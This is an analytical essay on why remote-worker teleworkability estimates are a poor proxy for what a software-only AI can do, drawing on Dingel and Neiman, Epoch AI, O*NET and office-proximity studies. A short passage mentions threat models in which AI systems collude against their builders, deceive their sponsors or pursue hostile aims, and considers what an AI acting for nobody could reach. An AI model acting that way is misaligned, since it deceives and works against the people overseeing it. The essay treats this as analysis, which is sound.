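# Why a remote human worker is a poor proxy for an AI confined to software

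## What does it mean to use a remote worker as a stand-in for a software-only AI?

Remote work, or telework, is work that people do away from their employer's premises, usually at home with a computer and an internet connection. During the COVID-19 pandemic of 2020, economists estimated how many jobs could be done this way, to find out how much of the economy could continue while workplaces were closed. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used such estimates to gauge how much work AI could do. They reason that if a person can do a job at home with only a computer, a capable enough AI with a computer could do it too, so the share of work that people can do from home is also the share open to AI. The remote worker thus serves as a measurable proxy for what AI could do, which nobody can measure yet.

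A job, or a task within a job, is teleworkable if the person who now does it could do all of it from home. A software-only AI is an AI that acts only through a networked computer. It can send messages, run programs, make payments, and command machines that other people have connected to the network. A program that sends instructions over the internet to a crate-moving warehouse robot fits this definition, but the robot itself does not.

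### Who reasons this way

The inference is plainest in an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The essay defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then labeled every task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves, as remote or not. It labeled about 34 percent of tasks as remote. The best-known earlier estimate, which two economists made with the pandemic in mind, is that people could do 37 percent of US jobs from home. The 34 percent figure counts individual tasks, whereas an occupation is the bundle of tasks that a kind of worker does. Only about 13 percent of occupations have all five of their most important tasks labeled remote.

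The essay counts the remote tasks and then supposes that AI does them. It treats economic output as a function of R, the number of remote workers, and N, the number of all other workers, and represents the spread of AI as a very large increase in R. In that equation, a digital worker and a human remote worker each count as one unit of R.

Other writers use the remote worker to define the kind of AI they mean, rather than to count jobs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes a system without a human body that can do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually",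 which he lists as text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. The system has no body, but it can order materials, give people directions, and control existing robots or laboratory equipment through a computer.

Discussions of AI still use the phrase "drop-in remote worker" from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on where AI was heading. He anticipated an agent, an AI that carries out long tasks by itself, which a company would take on like a new hire. It would message colleagues on Slack, use the company's software, and work alone for weeks to finish a project. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* made this description a milestone for the end of 2027, to be counted as met even if the developer kept the system for its own use. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mentions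 the drop-in remote worker in its first paragraph as something some researchers predict.

Forecasters also measure progress against remote work. Nikola Jurkovic, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI able to perform "95% of the remote labor that existed in 2022". In February 2026 he moved his median date for it from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, from April 2026, compares fifteen sets of forecasts using a similar definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely. According to Business Today's *End of work from home* (2025), Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, considers purely cognitive jobs that people do remotely on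 a computer particularly vulnerable.

Jurkovic and Amodei can choose any definition they like, since a definition cannot be false. Problems arise when someone uses the definition to estimate a quantity, as Epoch AI does, or applies it to everything its wording covers. Karnofsky's premise covers more than it seems to. A person working remotely from a computer can sign a lease, draw a salary and open a brokerage account, partly because she is clever enough to fill in the forms and partly because an employer and a bank have checked who she is. Assuming that an AI can do everything she can therefore means assuming that it has her legal standing as well as her intelligence.

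### The bookkeeper's login

A hypothetical bookkeeper works from home for a small wholesaler of building materials. Each morning she logs in to the firm's accounting program and online bank, matches incoming payments to invoices, and writes to customers who are late paying. Once a month she runs the payroll. Her job is teleworkable because she does all of it from home.

A remote worker relies on much that never appears on her screen. The firm saw her papers before it hired her. The bank has authorized her to release payments and sends a code to her phone when she does. Her wages go into an account in her name. When a supplier bills the firm for forty bags of cement but the delivery note shows thirty-six, she calls the warehouse foreman, who walks over and counts them.

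When the remote worker leaves, the firm gives her login to an AI. The firm becomes the AI's sponsor, the person or firm on whose behalf an AI acts and whose identity, accounts and staff it can use. The AI matches payments and writes to late-paying customers exactly as she did. Those tasks are within its direct reach, which covers whatever it can complete wholly through a computer. Counting the cement is within its indirect reach, which covers what it can get done by hiring, directing or persuading people, or by commanding connected machines. The AI messages the foreman, and he counts the bags because the request comes from the firm that pays him. For the payroll, the owner either releases the payments himself or arranges with the bank for the AI to prepare them under his authority.

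If the wholesaler closes but the AI keeps running on a server, acting for nobody, it still knows as much about bookkeeping as it did the week before. The old login may work until someone cancels it, but nobody authorizes its use any longer, including for payments from the firm's account. The AI has no account of its own and cannot prove its identity to a bank or an employer. The foreman has no reason to answer its messages unless it can pay him or persuade him to.

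These writers use the remote worker as a proxy both for AI that has a sponsor and for AI that has none or is deceiving the one it has. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker has a sponsor, because a company has taken it on and given it a place on Slack. Karnofsky considers AI systems that work together against the people who built them. These systems would be deceiving any sponsor they had. Amodei uses one definition for dangers ranging from AI that peacefully takes over people's jobs to AI with hostile aims of its own. A figure for teleworkable jobs is much more relevant to peaceful job replacement than to hostile AI.

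At least one forecasting question excludes remote jobs that would stay closed to an AI however well it worked. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability, the market *Will AI automate all remote jobs* leaves out every job that legally requires a human worker. In mid-2025, traders gave a 6 percent chance that AI would take over all the other remote jobs by January 2027.

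### Where the proxy errs, and in which direction

Four things that the bookkeeper has and the AI lacks make the proxy overstate what the AI can do.

- She has a body. She can open a letter from the tax office, sign a form in ink, or drive to the bank when the online service locks her out. None of this stops her job from counting as remote, because it takes place at home or comes up too seldom for anyone to record.
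- Her identity is one that others accept. This matters most where the law reserves work for licensed people. A therapist can see patients by video, which makes much of the job teleworkable, yet Tawil lists therapists among the workers who are probably safe for now. He names rules that protect licensed professionals as one obstacle to full automation, together with the slow progress of robotics and the wish of some customers to deal with a human being.
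- She can hold money in her own name, and so can be paid, pay others, and answer for a debt.
- She has colleagues on site. The foreman's walk to the cement appears in his job and not in hers, so that her job looks complete on a screen when it depends on someone else's legs.

A firm that sponsors an AI supplies most of the things on this list by letting the AI use its name, account and foreman. The AI still has no body and cannot perform acts that the law or a bank requires of a particular human being. An AI acting for nobody starts without a name, an account, a foreman or a body.

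The remote-worker test takes one person out of the firm and leaves everybody else in place, which makes the point about colleagues easy to miss. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes milestones based on how far output in a given sector would fall if all the humans stopped working there. In farming it would fall by 100 percent, however good the tractors were. In her terms, AI reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can first produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. An AI could replace the wholesaler's bookkeeper perfectly and still fall short of adequacy in running the wholesaler, because no cement would move without the foreman and the drivers. Cotra adds that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can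 easily double or triple the median forecast. A date for "95 percent of remote labour" is therefore a poor guide to when AI could manage without people.

The proxy also understates the AI in three other ways. The first two are speed and number. One bookkeeper works for one firm, or perhaps a few, at human reading speed. An AI may go through a month of invoices in minutes, and its owner can run many copies of it, each on a different firm's ledger. Amodei cautions that the physical world or slow software may hold such a system back. For example, the foreman takes as long to count bags for an AI as for a bookkeeper.

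The third difference is that some work is done in person only because a human does it. The wholesaler employs a man to walk the aisles every Friday and write down the stock. He cannot do that from home, so his job lowers the teleworkable share. If the firm fits its shelves with connected scales, software can receive the stock count as data and do the whole of his Friday round. Teleworkability depends on where a person has to be, and he had to be in the aisle only because he counted the stock by eye. The AI can take over the count only if somebody has bought the scales and given it permission to read them, so a sponsored AI is again far better placed than one acting for nobody.

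These errors do not simply cancel out, because they affect different quantities. The AI cannot complete some of a remote worker's tasks because it lacks a body, identity, account and colleagues. Connected scales let it complete other tasks that no remote worker ever had. Speed and copies increase how much of each task gets done without changing which tasks the AI can complete. A single percentage of teleworkable jobs can reflect at most the first two effects.

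### Access and skill

Whether the AI can replace the bookkeeper depends on whether it has access to the ledger, the bank and the foreman, and whether it has the skill to do the work well enough. Teleworkability concerns only access. The economists who estimated it didn't need to consider skill, because the workers already held the jobs and presumably did them well enough to keep them.

Tests of AI on remote work show how much a software-only AI can differ from a remote worker. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. Anyone with a computer could take on those projects, so the failures suggest a lack of skill. The same month, Tawil reported a far better result on GDPval, an OpenAI test built from tasks in forty-four occupations. Expert judges rated answers from GPT-5.4,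 a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's in 83 percent of cases. Either figure may have changed since then. But the gap between them comes from which tasks were chosen and how they were judged, and estimates of how many jobs people can do from home could not have predicted it.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from February 2026, a researcher ran a small version of the test on his own job by handing his computer tasks to AI tools, much as he would in an ordinary week. One task was to rebuild the interactive web page of a complicated economic model. He gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, all the access the task required, and it produced a page that ran but had too many errors and missing parts for him to use. He estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would succeed on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by late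 2027.

An AI can also have the skill for a job but lack the access. The AI that outlived the wholesaler might keep better books than the woman it replaced and still be unable to pay wages. Better training would improve its skill but wouldn't give it a bank account. Jurkovic's milestone requires only that an AI be able to perform the labour, so skill could be enough to meet it. The Manifold market also requires that AI systems be on sale, in use on a large scale, and doing the jobs with no human workers needed for any part of them. To meet that standard, an AI needs skill, access, and employers who choose to use it.

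## What do teleworkability figures assume about the worker?

The best-known teleworkability figure, 37 percent of US jobs, comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020). Dingel and Neiman inferred which jobs needed a workplace from workers' pre-pandemic answers to questions about their ordinary working conditions, rather than asking workers whether they could work from home.

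### How Dingel and Neiman sorted the jobs

The answers came from O*NET, which describes almost 1,000 occupations using questionnaires completed by people who hold the job or know it well. Dingel and Neiman used two of these questionnaires. One covers the setting of the work, such as weather, hazards and contact with other people. The other covers activities, such as handling objects or repairing machines, and workers rate how important each is to their job. The median occupation had about 25 respondents per question.

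From these questionnaires Dingel and Neiman drew fifteen conditions. If an occupation met any one of them, they coded the whole occupation as impossible to do from home. Seven conditions concern the setting:

- The average worker uses email less than once a month.
- The average worker deals with violent people at least once a week.
- Most workers are outdoors every day.
- The average worker faces disease or infection at least once a week.
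- The average worker risks minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week.
- The average worker spends most of the time walking or running.
- The average worker spends most of the time in protective or safety equipment.

The other eight each apply when workers rate one of these activities as very important: general physical activity such as lifting and climbing, handling and moving objects, controlling machines other than computers and vehicles, operating vehicles or mechanized equipment, dealing directly with the public, repairing mechanical equipment, repairing electronic equipment, and inspecting equipment, structures or materials.

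Dingel and Neiman classified an occupation as possible to do from home if it met none of the fifteen conditions. They did not look for positive signs, such as whether a firm keeps its files online. The wholesaler's bookkeeper would be classified as able to work from home because she writes emails every day, sits at a desk and does no repair work.

They then weighted each occupation by the number of people in it, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment figures for 2018. The occupations that passed held 37 percent of US jobs and, assuming that people in all occupations work the same hours, 46 percent of wages. The wage share is higher because jobs that people can do at home tend to pay more. The share of jobs that passed was 100 percent in computing and mathematics, 97 percent in law, 65 percent in office and administrative support, 5 percent among healthcare practitioners and zero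 in construction.

### Which answers excluded the most jobs

Protective equipment excluded more jobs than any other condition. Occupations whose workers wear it most of the time account for 39 percent of US jobs. Walking or running accounts for 29 percent, dealing with the public for 22 percent, rare use of email for 17 percent, and daily outdoor work for only 4 percent. Vehicles account for 6 percent and machines for 5 percent, although software can now control some of them.

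These shares overlap heavily because many jobs, such as a roofer's, fail several conditions. Occupations that fail only one condition hold just 14 percent of jobs, and for most of those jobs the condition is dealing with the public. O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* defines this activity as "performing for people or dealing directly with the public", and gives serving customers in restaurants and stores as an example. Dingel and Neiman's method codes telephone operators and travel agents as unable to work from home, probably because they deal with the public, even though telephone operators never do so in the same room. Dropping this condition would have raised the 37 percent by almost nine points.

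The result also depends on the cutoffs the economists chose for each answer. Workers rate the importance of an activity from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning "very important". According to a comparison by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the cutoff was 4.0 for activities such as handling objects and 4.5 for working outdoors. An occupation averaging 3.9 on handling objects passes this test, but one averaging 4.0 does not. Wiebe (2025), in *How many jobs can be done remotely?*, objects that Dingel and Neiman didn't justify these cutoffs. When he moved them all by half a point, the estimate was 59 percent with the more lenient cutoffs and 25 percent with the stricter ones.

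The 37 percent figure is rough even for its original purpose, because a change of half a point on a five-point scale can change it to 25 or 59 percent. An estimate for AI based on this figure has the same uncertainty, plus any that comes from applying it to AI.

### Why they call it an upper bound

Dingel and Neiman describe 37 percent as an upper bound on the share of jobs that might feasibly be done entirely from home. They excluded a job only if something clearly ruled this out, and they ignored many things that would merely make it difficult.

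Dingel and Neiman's method codes 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. They considered this sensible in April 2020, when many schools were teaching remotely. If they had coded teachers as unable to work from home, the estimated share of jobs that can be done from home would have fallen by about six percentage points, to roughly 31 percent. The two estimates differ only in whether a video lesson counts as doing the job, and in April 2020 the alternative was often no lesson at all.

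As a check, both economists scored each occupation themselves as 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether someone could do it from home. They agreed in about 85 percent of cases. Their average scores imply that 32 percent of jobs, accounting for 42 percent of wages, can be done from home, somewhat below the survey-based result.

The two methods disagree most sharply about a few occupations. The survey method counts childcare workers, couriers, ushers and mail clerks as able to work from home because they meet none of the fifteen conditions that would rule it out, but both economists judged that they could not. These cases are consistent with 37 percent being an upper bound. However, the survey method also excludes fundraisers, tax examiners, urban planners and travel agents, who both economists thought could work from home. Since some of the exclusions are wrong, 37 percent is not a strict upper bound, though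 the method probably overcounts more than it undercounts.

Hicks (2020), in *The number of people who can telework is higher than was estimated*, summarized the paper for the Bureau of Labor Statistics and reported the 37 percent figure without mentioning that the paper had presented it as an upper bound.

Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested the method on individuals, using a 2017–18 survey of about 10,000 employees. They counted people as teleworkers if they sometimes worked whole days at home and were paid for at least some of that time. Only about 4 percent of workers in the occupations the method excluded teleworked, so the exclusions were right about 96 percent of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because only about 13 percent of the whole sample teleworked, and a rule that excluded every occupation would have been right 87 percent of the time. The survey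 is even weaker evidence about the jobs that passed, since about three quarters of the people in them did not telework and their employers may not have offered it.

### Counting tasks instead of jobs

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, wanted to predict which tasks AI agents might soon take over, so he looked at the individual tasks within occupations. GPT-4o labeled whether each task could be done remotely, based on its short O*NET description, and Barnett checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. He found that 34 percent of tasks could be done remotely. All of the top five tasks could be done remotely in 13 percent of occupations, and all of the top three in 18 percent.

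Barnett was surprised that so few occupations came out as fully remote, because Dingel and Neiman had put the share of jobs at 37 percent. He suggests that the results differ because the two studies had different purposes. During the pandemic, people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person, such as a doctor's appointment by video, while he was asking about ordinary times.

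Differences in method probably matter too. Dingel and Neiman presumed that a job could be done from home unless an answer ruled it out, whereas GPT-4o had to classify each task from its description. The units also differ, since Barnett's 13 percent is a share of occupations, with rare and common ones counted equally, and the 37 percent is a share of jobs.

Estimates based on task descriptions are not always low. Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021), in *Who and how many can work from home?*, recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read descriptions from an international list of occupations and judge whether someone could do the tasks at home. They applied these judgments to Norwegian employment data and estimated that 38 percent of jobs could be done from home. The comparison with Barnett is loose because Norway has a different mix of jobs from the United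 States, but it suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how researchers combine tasks into jobs.

A job with many remote tasks isn't necessarily a remote job, because the worker has to do every necessary task. Suppose a job has 20 necessary tasks and software has a 95 percent chance of being able to reach each one. If these chances are independent, the software can reach all 20 tasks in about 36 percent of such jobs (0.95^20). Nearly two thirds of the jobs therefore contain at least one task it can't reach, even though it reaches 19 of the 20 on average.

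| Chance of reaching each task | Chance of reaching all 5 tasks | Chance of reaching all 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 59 percent | 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 77 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 82 percent |

To reach every task in nine out of ten of these 20-task jobs, software would need a 99.5 percent chance on each task.

Barnett's numbers show that real tasks are not independent. If remote tasks were scattered at random and made up 34 percent of the top five tasks as well, only about half a percent of occupations would have all five remote. He found 13 percent. Remote tasks cluster in occupations such as accounting, where nearly all the work happens on a screen, and are rare in others, such as roofing. If they clustered perfectly, all five tasks would be remote in 34 percent of occupations. The actual figure is between these extremes, so assuming independence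 exaggerates the gap between tasks and jobs, but there is still a gap without that assumption.

Workers' own reports suggest the same clustering. Dingel and Neiman cite research by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais in which the median worker said they could do only 6 percent of their job from home, while many people in computing and finance could do most of theirs.

The task figure gives a better idea of how much work has moved to software, while the job figure is more useful for judging whether a firm can do without a worker altogether. If an AI takes over 19 of a bookkeeper's 20 tasks, the firm may need her for only an hour a week, but it still needs someone to do the twentieth task. The task figure is also only a rough measure of the work moved, since a task on O*NET's list may take five minutes or most of the day.

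*Working from home for good?*, a study of German firms, used employers' answers to estimate that about 25 percent of workers outside the public sector could work from home. Other estimates for Germany, most of them based on workers' answers or job characteristics, range from 29 to 56 percent. The study suggests that employers may leave out people who could do only a small part of their work at home, or who would not have enough of such work to fill whole days.

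Even a perfect list of tasks would give only an average for each occupation. *Work Tasks That Can Be Done from Home*, by Adams, Boneva and colleagues, surveyed workers in the United States and Britain and found that the share of tasks they could do from home varied considerably within occupations as well as between them. Dingel and Neiman's method would give the same code to a bookkeeper who receives every invoice by email and to one who collects them from a tray in the warehouse office.

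### What the questionnaire leaves out

O*NET's *Work Context Questionnaire* has 57 questions, nearly all of them about "your current job". Someone with a job has usually been through an employer's checks, receives wages and knows where the office is. No question covers these facts, because they would be true of almost everyone who answered.

| What the worker has | Closest question in the questionnaire | What the answer does not reveal |
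|---|---|---|
| Standing to sign | How her decisions affect other people and her employer's finances | Whether her signature binds the firm, or whether the law requires a licensed person |
| A payroll account | None | Whether she can receive wages or hold money |
| The option of going in | How much of her time she spends walking, or how often she works outdoors | Whether she can come in on the rare day when someone has to |
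| Someone at the office | How much contact she has with others, and how important teamwork is | Whether a colleague does the physical part of her work |

The question about decisions comes close to measuring legal standing, but it doesn't separate workers who have it from those who don't. A purchasing manager whose signature commits the firm to a purchase and an analyst who can only recommend one could both truthfully answer that their decisions have large effects on the firm's money.

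Teleworkability figures also assume that the worker holds any licence the job requires. The job description above the questions in O*NET's *Work Activities* questionnaire for registered nurses ends with "Licensing or registration required," but none of Dingel and Neiman's fifteen conditions concerns a licence. This makes sense for their purpose, since a lawyer working from home is still licensed to practise. But the 97 percent of legal jobs they count as possible from home therefore includes work that the law reserves for licensed lawyers.

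Teleworkability figures leave out the worker's option of going in because they classify occupations by averages and by what people do most of the time. Suppose a bookkeeper for a wholesaler goes in one morning a month to sign papers and look for a missing delivery note. She would still report that she sits for most of her working hours and rarely wears safety equipment. Her occupation would count as teleworkable even if nobody could close the month's accounts without that visit.

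The method judges each occupation separately, so it leaves out the colleagues a remote worker depends on. A bookkeeper can work from home partly because a mail clerk at the firm opens the post and scans the invoices, yet the survey method codes mail clerks as able to work from home too. The economists' own scores correct this mistake, but they do not record that the bookkeeper depends on the clerk. Dingel and Neiman recognize the general problem and warn against using their share of teleworkable jobs to estimate output under a lockdown, because there are "likely important complementarities" between jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they cannot.

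Dingel and Neiman left out some information that was available. O*NET also has questions about how often a job requires face-to-face discussions and how physically close workers are to other people. Researchers have used these questions to build a separate index of face-to-face work, according to ICPSR, an archive of social science data. In *The Ability to Work Remotely*, Langemeier and Tito (2022) call Dingel and Neiman's index a measure of "no physical presence" and set it beside an index of "remote communications". "No physical presence" is a more exact label than "jobs that can be done at home", because the fifteen conditions mostly identify reasons a worker has to be physically in a particular place.

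Adding the questions on face-to-face contact would probably lower the teleworkable share, but it would not account for the worker's standing to sign or payroll account. A survey can separate occupations only by the ways its respondents differ, and almost all of these respondents can sign their names and receive their pay. An AI that acts for nobody may be unable to do either, and a high teleworkability score for the job does not show whether the AI can.

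### A measure for a lockdown

Dingel and Neiman reasonably left these questions out. They wanted to know who could keep working while workplaces were closed, partly so that governments could direct support to those who could not. A lockdown moved the bookkeeper from her office to her home but did not change her contract, her bank account or her authority to release payments, so asking about these would not have helped them find out whether she could keep working.

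For that purpose the measure worked fairly well. Dingel and Neiman compared their estimates for 26 European countries with a survey of more than 85,000 people. The estimates closely matched the share who had started working from home because of the pandemic. They also cite a US survey in which 35 percent of respondents worked entirely from home in May 2020.

Before Dingel and Neiman, the economist Alan Blinder used a similar method to judge which US jobs could move abroad. Dingel and Neiman could not reuse his index, because a job that can move to another country cannot necessarily move to a worker's home. All textile manufacturing jobs could move overseas, for example, but nobody can run a textile mill from a living room. Both indexes concern where a person does a job, but applying either one to AI replaces that person with software.

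## What do remote workers still do in person or through colleagues on site?

Most people who work from home also go in to a workplace. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports on a monthly online survey of US workers aged 20 to 64. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 12 percent of full-time employees worked all their days at home in the week they described. Another 26 percent split the week between home and the workplace, and 62 percent worked on site every day.

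Fully remote and hybrid workers make up 38 percent of full-time employees. That is almost the same as the share of jobs that Dingel and Neiman estimated could be done entirely from home, but only about a third of these workers were at home all week. The two groups also only partly overlap, since remote work is often available in some occupations that Dingel and Neiman classified as impossible to do entirely from home, such as travel agent.

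### Hybrid work as evidence of physical presence

Job advertisements show a similar gap. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to identify which of nearly 600 million advertisements from five English-speaking countries offered at least one remote day a week. Among occupations that Dingel and Neiman classified as possible to do entirely from home, the average share of US advertisements offering any remote work in 2025 was 16 percent, compared with 4 percent among other occupations. Kindergarten teachers are classified as able to work from home, but advertisements for them offer remote work less often than those for almost any other job.

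The 16 percent includes hybrid and fully remote jobs. After reading a sample of advertisements, Hansen and colleagues judged that hybrid jobs were more common, but they did not measure the split. They also think their method misses some remote work, because employers may allow it without advertising it.

Physical work doesn't account for the whole difference between 37 percent and 12 percent, because employers often require attendance for other reasons. In 2025, Lockheed Martin offered remote work in nearly all its advertisements for managers, while Boeing, which also makes aircraft, offered it in about 10 percent. Managers at Boeing probably don't do that much more physical work. Across all US employers with at least 100 advertisements, 91 percent of the variation in remote offers was between firms in the same industry. Employees also want more fully remote jobs than employers offer, according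 to Barrero and colleagues.

But some of the 12 percent go in occasionally. Respondents report where they worked full days, of six hours or more, during a single week. A bookkeeper who visits the office one morning a month would appear fully remote in at least three weeks out of four. The survey can also miss a short visit on a day worked mostly at home. WorldatWork, an association for people who manage pay and benefits, cites government time-use data in which 35 percent of people did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked, and 70 percent did some or all of it at their workplace. These shares add up to 105 percent, so at least 5 percent must have worked in both places on the same day.

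The share of fully remote employees is a poor measure of how many jobs need no physical presence. It leaves out people whose employers make them come in unnecessarily and includes people whose necessary visits are too short or rare to appear in the data. The tasks these people go in to do are more informative.

### What people go in to do

*The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) describes a typical hybrid week. Employees go in from Tuesday to Thursday for meetings, presentations, training, mentoring, and lunches with colleagues and clients. They stay home on Monday and Friday for work that needs concentration. Fully remote employees tend to do payroll processing, telephone sales and support, computer support, or routine administration. These jobs involve little teamwork, and managers can easily check the results.

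Almost all the listed office activities involve other people rather than objects. An AI can attend a presentation by video and does not need lunch. An AI doing a professional job may therefore not need a body for much of the time that human workers spend in the office.

Clerical work seems to involve more physical tasks. *New Swinburne x Fair Work Commission report reveals insights into WFH* (Swinburne University of Technology, 2025) describes an Australian survey of administrative assistants, receptionists, bookkeepers and their employers. When employers named barriers to working from home, 43 percent said the role could not be done remotely, 36 percent said collaboration was harder, and 28 percent said the role required meeting clients in person. Even so, 55 percent of employers offered home working for all or most clerical roles. Receptionists probably account for some of the 43 percent,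 and the figure does not measure how many hours of physical work prevented remote working.

A few hypothetical cases show what these physical tasks can look like in a job that someone does mostly on a screen.

- **Receiving goods.** A courier brings a pallet of tiles to the building-materials wholesaler and asks for a signature. Two boxes are crushed. Before the driver leaves, somebody at the door has to refuse the boxes or write the damage on the delivery note. The bookkeeper needs that note when she disputes the bill.
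- **Handling paper and equipment.** A customer posts back a signed credit agreement. Somebody has to open the envelope, scan the pages and file the original. Software can do the rest once the scan exists, but it can't start without it.
- **Inspecting a site.** An auditor checks a firm's accounts from home for most of the year, then visits the warehouse to watch the staff count the stock. She picks a pallet that they did not expect her to pick and opens a carton to make sure there is something in it.
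- **Meeting a client.** A builder who buys a lot of cement wants the sales manager to walk round his site with him before he signs next year's contract. A video call would cover the same points, but he might give the contract to a supplier who turns up.
- **Restarting a machine.** A server stops responding to commands, and somebody has to go to it and hold down the power button.

Some of these tasks require a person more firmly than others. Someone has to handle the envelope physically, and someone has to see the crushed boxes and make a decision on the spot. The builder's demand comes from his preference, which could change.

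Firms can also redesign some of the work. The wholesaler, for example, could fit connected scales to its shelves, ask customers to sign electronically, or put a camera over the loading door.

### Remote jobs that depend on on-site jobs

One person's remote job can depend on another person being on site. Suppose an engineer looks after a firm's servers from home. She can correct settings, install updates and restart most machines by typing commands. One night a network card fails in one of the servers, and her commands no longer reach it. She calls a technician in the server room, who reads the warning lights to her, replaces the card and turns the machine back on.

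She did nearly all of that repair, since she worked out the fault and told him what to do. He may have spent only ten minutes on it, but the server would have stayed off without him. Those ten minutes count as on-site work, like the foreman's walk to the cement. If the firm installed a power switch that she controlled over the network, she could restart the machine herself, but she would still need him to replace the card.

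Looking at jobs one at a time can therefore overstate how many could be remote at once. If the wholesaler had two accounts clerks, either could work from home as long as the other stayed to open the post. A researcher who asked each clerk separately might count two teleworkable jobs, although only one clerk could work from home at a time.

When Australian employers explained why they had refused to let clerical staff work from home, 24 percent said that the tasks could not be done there and 22 percent said that it would be difficult to change other employees' arrangements, according to the Australian Payroll Association's *Research Examines Work from Home Practices Under the Clerks Private Sector Award*. A list of the applicant's own tasks would not reveal the second reason, because it concerns the rest of the staff.

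Where managers work can also depend on where their staff work. In shops, hotels and factories, where most staff have to be on site, managers mostly work on site too, even though their own tasks might consist largely of schedules and emails.

### What sitting near coworkers adds

Some of the value of going into the office comes from being close to colleagues. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) measured this among software engineers at a large US online retailer between 2019 and 2024. Before an engineer's code went live, colleagues reviewed it and left written comments. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart.

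Before the offices closed in 2020, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9 percent more comments on each program than engineers on split teams. The closure made every team remote and reduced the comments that engineers on one-building teams received by 18.3 percent relative to the split teams, or about one and a half comments per program. This is the change to expect if sitting together had led engineers to receive more comments. Comments from people outside the engineers' teams showed no such change, which makes different projects a less likely explanation.

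Engineers whose teammates worked ten minutes away received no more comments than those whose teammates were spread across the country. Engineers who shared a building also exchanged 14.5 percent fewer comments when one teammate worked elsewhere, because the whole team tended to move its meetings online.

The comments seem to have improved the code. After the firm asked engineers to come in three days a week, those with teammates at the same site became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those with distant teammates to introduce a bug so serious that the firm immediately undid the change. Such bugs occurred in 3.5 percent of programs overall. This comparison is weaker than the one around the office closure, because engineers with distant teammates tended to be older and to have been at the firm longer. Emanuel and colleagues adjusted for both, but other differences may remain.

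Proximity also lowered senior engineers' output. Before the closure, those on one-building teams wrote about 0.8 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, probably because they spent more time helping others. The gap was large, since a typical engineer wrote about two programs a month in the firm's main code. The gap disappeared once everyone worked from home.

Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yang and others as evidence that remote work splits a company's staff into groups that communicate mainly among themselves. In their reading, studies of experienced workers tend to find that remote work increases the quantity of output, while studies of less experienced workers more often find that it lowers quality.

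### Which of these losses an AI would share

A fully remote employee already works without colleagues nearby, so an AI that replaces her is no worse off in this respect. The loss of nearby colleagues matters when comparing an AI with hybrid employees, who still see colleagues several days a week, or with remote employees who used to work in the office.

The benefits of office work can last after people start working from home. While all the retailer's engineers were working remotely, those who had previously sat with their team were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs than those who had not, because they still used what they had learned in the office. People who did their jobs successfully from home during the pandemic had often spent years on site first, whereas a newly installed AI has no such experience.

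Whether that puts the AI at a disadvantage depends on what the engineers learned. A capable AI already has general programming skill, as an experienced recruit does. The retailer turned to experienced recruits when it could no longer train people face to face. Over half of the engineers it hired while the offices were open were under 29, compared with less than a third during the closure. But even an experienced recruit has to learn the firm's own tools and habits. An AI can read whatever has been written down about these, including every old code review, but it has to ask colleagues about the rest.

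Asking may be easier for an AI than for a person. About half of the lost comments came from follow-up exchanges, in which engineers who sat apart from their teammates asked fewer questions about the reviews they received. Women who no longer sat near their teammates received comments from 14.7 percent fewer people per program, while the change for men was negligible. Emanuel and colleagues think women were more reluctant to seek feedback remotely. An AI can be told to ask whenever it is unsure, so this part of the loss probably comes from a human reluctance that an AI need not share.

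The other half came from reviewers, who wrote fewer initial comments. This loss could carry over to an AI, because it depends on how much effort people make for a colleague they never see. But no engineer in the study reviewed an AI's code. People might review it more carefully because they distrust it, or less carefully because no author will be upset if it fails. Client relationships raise the same uncertainty. The builder who wants to meet his supplier will still want to, even if the AI has no difficulty with the call.

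### When an AI can message the same colleagues

However, if a firm replaces its remote engineer with an AI, the AI can call the same technician in the server room, and he will still do the repair.

This reply is largely right for a job that was already fully remote, because the firm had arranged for someone else to open the post and restart the servers before it started using the AI.

The reply works less well for hybrid jobs, which outnumber fully remote ones by about two to one among full-time US employees, because hybrid employees do some of the physical work themselves on their office days. Suppose forty employees each spend an hour a week on deliveries, paper and equipment. If AI takes over everything else, forty hours of physical work remain, enough for one full-time job. The firm can then do without thirty-nine of the forty, or all of them if other staff have time to do the physical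 work.

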